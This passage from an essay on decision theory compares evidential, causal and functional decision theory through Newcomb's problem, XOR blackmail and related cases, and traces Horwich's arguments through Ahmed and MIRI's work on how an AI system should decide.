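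Gallow discusses a case that shows how demanding this is. Santa has left one present for you and one for your sister. One is a toy and the other a lump of coal, and an oracle tells you that the present you are about to put a sticker on contains the toy. Gallow says it makes no difference whether you put the sticker on your own present, because a sticker cannot change what is in the box. He reports that Price thinks putting it on your own would cause Santa to have given you the toy. Gallow admits that intuition strongly favours your own present, but he attributes this to an illusion in which you mistake control over what you will have reason to believe about the toy for control over the toy. It will seem to Price that Gallow has simply assumed that the past is beyond your control.

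Ahmed has an argument against holding the past fixed that does not need an oracle. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes that earlier events determine everything she does, though she is still free. She must choose between two bets on the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was one that would cause her to take Bet 2.

| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
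| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better in each column, so CDT recommends it if CDT holds yesterday's events fixed. But she can work out in advance that if she takes Bet 1, the proposition is false and she loses $1, and that if she takes Bet 2, it is true and she wins $1.

Schwarz replies in *Decision-making under determinism* that if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together settle what the agent does, so a causalist who considers a different act has to let one of them vary. Schwarz also considers Cian Dorr's view that in a deterministic world the past would have been different if one had acted differently. Combined with a version of CDT that uses "if I were to" conditionals, this view implies that Suzie should take Bet 2. Ahmed objects that such a theory is no longer causal, since her bet does not cause yesterday's state of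 the world. Schwarz points out that many causalists may not mind, because they accept CDT on the basis of Newcomb's problem and not a particular view of causation. But they would then need to explain why yesterday's state can vary with Suzie's bet while the contents of the box cannot vary with the choice of boxes. The obvious answer is that the past would differ only in minute details, which is plausible but no longer relies on the simple idea that the past is fixed.

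### Doing one thing and hoping for another

Horwich's last reason is that CDT implicitly distinguishes what one ought to do from what one ought to hope for. Suppose a two-boxer has made her choice but, before the boxes are opened, forgets what it was. She should hope that she took one box, because the opaque box is then probably full, even though she thinks that choice would have been irrational. Likewise, while she is still deciding, she should hope that she will take one box. *Two-boxing is irrational* begins from the fact that anyone who trusts the predictor, including a committed two-boxer, must be very confident of getting the million if she one-boxes.

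EDT leaves no gap between acting and hoping, because it uses the same number to measure how good an act is as news and how good it is as a choice. Jeffrey saw no practical difference between the two, since, as he put it, "you make the news". One-boxers find the two-boxer's state of mind very strange. She hopes she will take one box, and nothing prevents her from doing so, yet she takes both. People often hope for things they can't bring about, but she is hoping for a free act of her own.

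Lewis instead accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", which means choosing acts because they would be good news about things one cannot control. On this view, the two-boxer wants the box to be full. She would be glad to learn that she had one-boxed, but only because it would be a sign that the box is full, not because it would make the box full.

Price quotes a passage in which Lewis traces the disagreement to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers rely on "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers on "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". Both can be true of the same person. Hope naturally follows the first, because hope depends on what one expects to find out. The two sides disagree about whether choice should follow the second, so Horwich cannot assume that hope and choice must coincide.

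Gallow has a case that tests Lewis's charge without the extra $1,000. Two boxes contain the same amount of money, and you may take either. Each contains $100 if a very reliable predictor foresaw that you would take the left box, and $10 if it foresaw that you would take the right. Under CDT it makes no difference which you take, though you should be happier to find yourself taking the left. Under EDT the left box is worth $90 more.

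If the left box costs $80 and the right one is free, an evidentialist pays for the left. A friend who can see $100 in each box watches her spend $80 on something she could have had for free, which Lewis found absurd. But if the predictor takes the charge into account, people who pay leave with $20 and people who refuse leave with $10. An evidentialist will find it just as absurd to refuse and then wish one had paid.

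Gallow accepts the gap between acting and hoping. He writes that sometimes "you should be distressed to learn that you are choosing rationally", and he takes this to be a lesson of Newcomb's problem. In a milder, everyday case, a patient may hope to climb the stairs without getting out of breath, because that would show that her heart is healthy, but she would gain nothing by resting on every landing to avoid breathlessness. An evidentialist can agree, because if she rests, reaching the top without getting out of breath no longer shows that her heart is healthy. But one-boxing is still evidence that the opaque box is full even when someone does it for the sake of that evidence, so the comparison does not show that the one-boxer is making the same mistake as a patient who rests.

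## One-boxing after Horwich, from later evidentialists to MIRI

Evidentialists kept defending one-boxing after 1985, and a second group later adopted it for different reasons. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian AI safety organisation, asked what decision procedure an advanced AI system should follow. They concluded that it should take one box, but they rejected EDT as well as CDT.

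### Who drew on the article

Horwich's clearest influence is on Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The index lists Horwich on six pages, where Ahmed introduces Newcomb's problem, discusses self-knowledge and the tickle defence, and begins the long treatment of the standard problem. The book's strategy is also much like the article's. Ahmed treats EDT as the simpler theory and asks causalists to show that their more complex theory leads to better choices. He looks for a case where it does in medicine, economics, psychology and quantum physics, and argues that none of these fields provides one.

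One of Ahmed's examples reverses Newcomb's problem, with a causal connection but no correlation. A medieval soldier can spend his last thirty florins on armour or on getting drunk. A predictor has told him that he will be dead by the end of tomorrow's battle, and such predictions are right 99% of the time whether or not the person wears armour. Armour protects people, but buying it gives this soldier no evidence that he will survive. According to EDT he should therefore get drunk, and it is hard to see what he would gain by buying armour instead.

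MIRI's papers do not show the same debt to Horwich. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), and Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) do not cite him. The 2017 paper does cite Ahmed's book, once for problems in which EDT does better than CDT and once for the causalist's refusal to pay for a coin in Death in Damascus, but Ahmed's index does not list Horwich for either topic. The paper also names earlier writers with similar ideas, including Wolfgang Spohn, Gary Drescher and David Gauthier, but not Horwich.

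Horwich's ideas may have reached MIRI indirectly. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper cites Marion Ledwig's dissertation on Newcomb's problem, which the LessWrong post *Newcomb's Problem standard positions* recommends as a summary of much of the earlier thinking. But citing a survey does not show that Yudkowsky took a particular argument from it. Where MIRI's conclusions resemble Horwich's, the citations justify calling the resemblance a parallel, but not evidence of influence.

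### Choosing the output of a computation

Nozick challenged one-boxers to say why they reject dominance reasoning in Newcomb's problem but accept it in cases like the smoking gene. Yudkowsky answers by imagining that people could bind themselves in advance, and argues that the two problems then differ even by CDT's own standards. A follower of CDT would bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examined her, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would have no reason to bind herself not to smoke, since that would not change her genes.

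Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) explains the difference by treating a decision as the output of an abstract computation. The predictor foresees your choice by running the same computation, or a good enough model of it. Under TDT, you should therefore choose as if you were fixing the output wherever the computation occurs, including in the predictor's model.

This does not require influencing the past. Yudkowsky discusses a version of the problem by Martin Gardner in which the second box contains a large number, and you win the million if the number is prime. The predictor chose a prime only if it foresaw one-boxing. Gardner pointed out that nobody can make a composite number prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, but adds that if the world is deterministic, nobody can change their own decision either. People still determine what they decide, and he thinks they can determine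 a fixed prediction in the same sense. Horwich might have welcomed the view that earlier events are relevant, though his abstract does not mention computation.

Functional decision theory (FDT), TDT's successor, makes the idea more precise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the predictor and the chooser to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but it would make no sense to imagine one of them correctly showing something other than 7,336 while the other stayed the same. They call this *subjunctive dependence*. Leaving out what the agent has observed, the three theories tell her to choose the act *a* that maximises:

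EDT: E(V | Act = a)

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(Function = a))

E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *do* operator, which sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates whatever depends on it, and leaves everything else unchanged. CDT applies it to the physical act, so the prediction doesn't change. FDT applies it to the output of the agent's decision function, on which both the act and the prediction depend. FDT therefore gives the two acts the same expected values as EDT and recommends one-boxing.

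In the smoking case, FDT agrees with CDT that the agent should smoke. Whether she has the gene does not depend on a prediction of her decision, so its probability stays the same when she imagines deciding differently. But Yudkowsky and Soares, who criticise both EDT and CDT, do not think this counts for much against EDT. They accept that the tickle defence lets evidentialists smoke, and they point out that smoking and the disease would not be correlated in a population of EDT followers who all abstained. They recommend that philosophers abandon the example. This supports Horwich's claim that familiar cases do not decide between EDT and CDT.

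FDT also recommends the same act as EDT in Death in Damascus. When the man imagines fleeing, he imagines that the appointment book lists Aleppo, so whatever he currently expects to do, he stays and saves the fare. FDT thus avoids the instability behind Horwich's second objection to CDT without using EDT's conditional credences.

EDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing in the standard problem, but they give different recommendations when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor filled the second box only if it foresaw that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full, and you now see the million. EDT recommends taking both boxes, because you already know what they contain and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because it compares the possible outputs of the procedure you follow on seeing a full box. If that output were "take both",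 you would probably be looking at an empty box. Assuming you would take both on seeing an empty box, the expected payoffs under FDT are $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for taking it.

Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class were evidentialists. Many of them agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning would also support one-boxing with transparent boxes. One class is weak evidence, but it suggests that the popularity of one-boxing may not support the theory Horwich was defending.

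### Are one-boxers right because they end up richer?

MIRI's main argument for one-boxing is that, against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxers leave with far more money on average than two-boxers. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the taunt that one-boxers can direct at two-boxers. Ahmed discusses it at length, but Horwich does not list it in his abstract among his reasons for rejecting CDT.

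Causalists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. In a comparison Yudkowsky reports, a superintelligence might pay people for believing that the sky is green, but that would not make the belief rational. Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison fails because anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, whatever their reasons. They call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

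Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the notion of fairness needs work. Suppose someone punishes you for doing whatever a copy of a particular FDT agent does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent always receives it, while followers of other theories may avoid it. The problem seems unfair to the FDT agent, but they have no general way to turn it into an equally hard problem for everyone else. Until they do, the claim that FDT wins every fair problem is hard to test.

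Causalists also have a reply that does not accuse anyone of irrationality, which Ian Wells develops in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019). About 990 of every 1,000 one-boxers had a full box in front of them, compared with about ten of every 1,000 two-boxers. Two-boxers left with $1,000 more than one-boxers whose box had the same contents. Comparing the two groups' average winnings therefore means comparing people who had very different opportunities. Wells also constructs a case in which, he argues, followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT despite having the same opportunities.

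A one-boxer will answer that people had different opportunities because of what they were going to choose. That is a good answer if the prediction counts as depending on the choice, but causalists deny that it does. So the figures are striking, but neither they nor the dominance table settle the argument. Horwich's four reasons don't depend on the figures, and a causalist cannot dismiss those reasons by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality.

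MIRI also argues that a good decision theory should endorse its own use. A follower of CDT who expected to meet predictors would want to stop following it in those future problems. This matters to someone designing an AI system, who has to choose a procedure before the system faces any predictor. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causalists, including Joyce, accept the inconsistency. They can say that adopting a procedure and choosing a box are different acts with different effects, so one may have reason to do the first but not the second. EDT does not pass MIRI's test either. Its followers would bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000 in the transparent problem, and would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the million.

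### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares use a problem from Soares and Fallenstein to argue that EDT gives bad advice even to people who know themselves perfectly. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and foresees how you would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. She sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true (logicians call this XOR): you have no termites and would pay, or you have termites and would refuse. The letter explains all this. Assume for simplicity that she makes no mistakes.

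| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay | Gets the letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| Someone who would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose you have received the letter. If you pay, you can be certain that you have no termites, so you lose only $1,000. If you refuse, you can be certain that you have them, and you lose $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. But paying doesn't affect whether you have termites, and people who would pay are as likely to have them as people who would refuse. If one house in a hundred is infested, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $10,000. The predictor expects to make the extra $990 from each follower of EDT.

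CDT recommends refusing because paying cannot affect the infestation. FDT also recommends refusing, but based on what would have happened if your decision procedure had a different output: you might not have received the letter, but you would have had the same termites.

The dollar amounts in the original version make the policy of paying look worse. Soares and Fallenstein describe an automated trader that assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal costing it $150 million and receives a demand for $100 million. A trader that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $600,000 for one that would refuse.

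The tickle defence does not help here. In the smoking case, a desire you can notice links the act to the gene, but in XOR blackmail the link is the letter itself. Once the letter has arrived, refusing to pay is evidence that the house is infested, however much you know about your own beliefs and desires. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only way to stop an EDT follower from paying is to make her certain that she won't, which leaves her with no credences conditional on paying.

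One evidentialist reply is that the figures depend on whom we count. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Since you know you received the letter, an evidentialist may say that recipients are the group that matters. This is consistent, but it makes the argument from wealth less useful to her, because a two-boxer can also group people by their situation and point out that among those whose boxes were full, two-boxers did better.

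Another answer is to choose a policy instead of an act. Soares and Fallenstein discuss *updateless decision theory*, which selects a plan for responding to every possible observation. An evidentialist could evaluate such plans using the credences she had before the letter came. At that point a plan to refuse is worth $990 more than a plan to pay, and neither plan is evidence about termites. This solves the problem without appealing to causation, but it gives up the theory Horwich defended, which evaluates acts using everything the agent knows. It also brings back the gap he objected to in CDT between what an agent ought to do and what she should hope to do. Once the letter has arrived, she ought to refuse but should hope to find herself paying, because that would mean she had no termites.

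In their 2024 article, Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis that EDT manages the news, but they think Newcomb's problem does not prove it, since FDT also recommends one-boxing and does not manage the news. The evidence against EDT therefore has to come from other cases. If they are right, Horwich could be correct to recommend one-boxing and still have chosen the wrong theory.

### What FDT gives up

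Horwich's appeal to simplicity gives more reason to reject FDT than to reject CDT. CDT requires a model of what causes what, and FDT also requires a model of how events depend on mathematical facts. An FDT agent must also imagine her decision function giving an output that it logically cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call discovering how events depend on mathematical facts perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

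FDT also sometimes recommends an act other than the one the agent should hope to perform. In XOR blackmail, it recommends refusing to pay, although the recipient should hope that she pays. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, it recommends leaving $1,000 that the agent would be glad to find herself taking.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks advice of this second kind is plainly wrong. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines that you must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill you if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right box. Under FDT, you should take the left box, since people who would do so almost never find a bomb in it. But you can see the bomb, so under both EDT and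 CDT you should take the right box and pay the $100.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept similar advice in a blackmail case. A blackmailer threatens to release information that would cost you $1,000,000 unless you pay her $1,000, and she makes the threat only if she predicts that you will pay. If she wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing even when you know she has made a mistake and you will lose the million. They defend refusing on the grounds that the best policy requires it. Their position is coherent, but anyone who follows it must accept a sure loss for the sake of situations they know they are not in.

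MacAskill also objects that a predictor need not model anyone's reasoning. She might rely on nationality, if Scots tended to take one box and the English two. Neal's predictor similarly uses facts such as age and grades. Your age does not depend on the output of your decision function, so FDT holds the prediction fixed and recommends two-boxing. EDT still recommends one-boxing if the correlation is strong enough and persists given what you know about yourself. One-boxers would be richer on average here too, and a defender of FDT would have to say that they merely belonged to groups with fuller boxes, which is how causalists answer the argument from wealth in the original problem.
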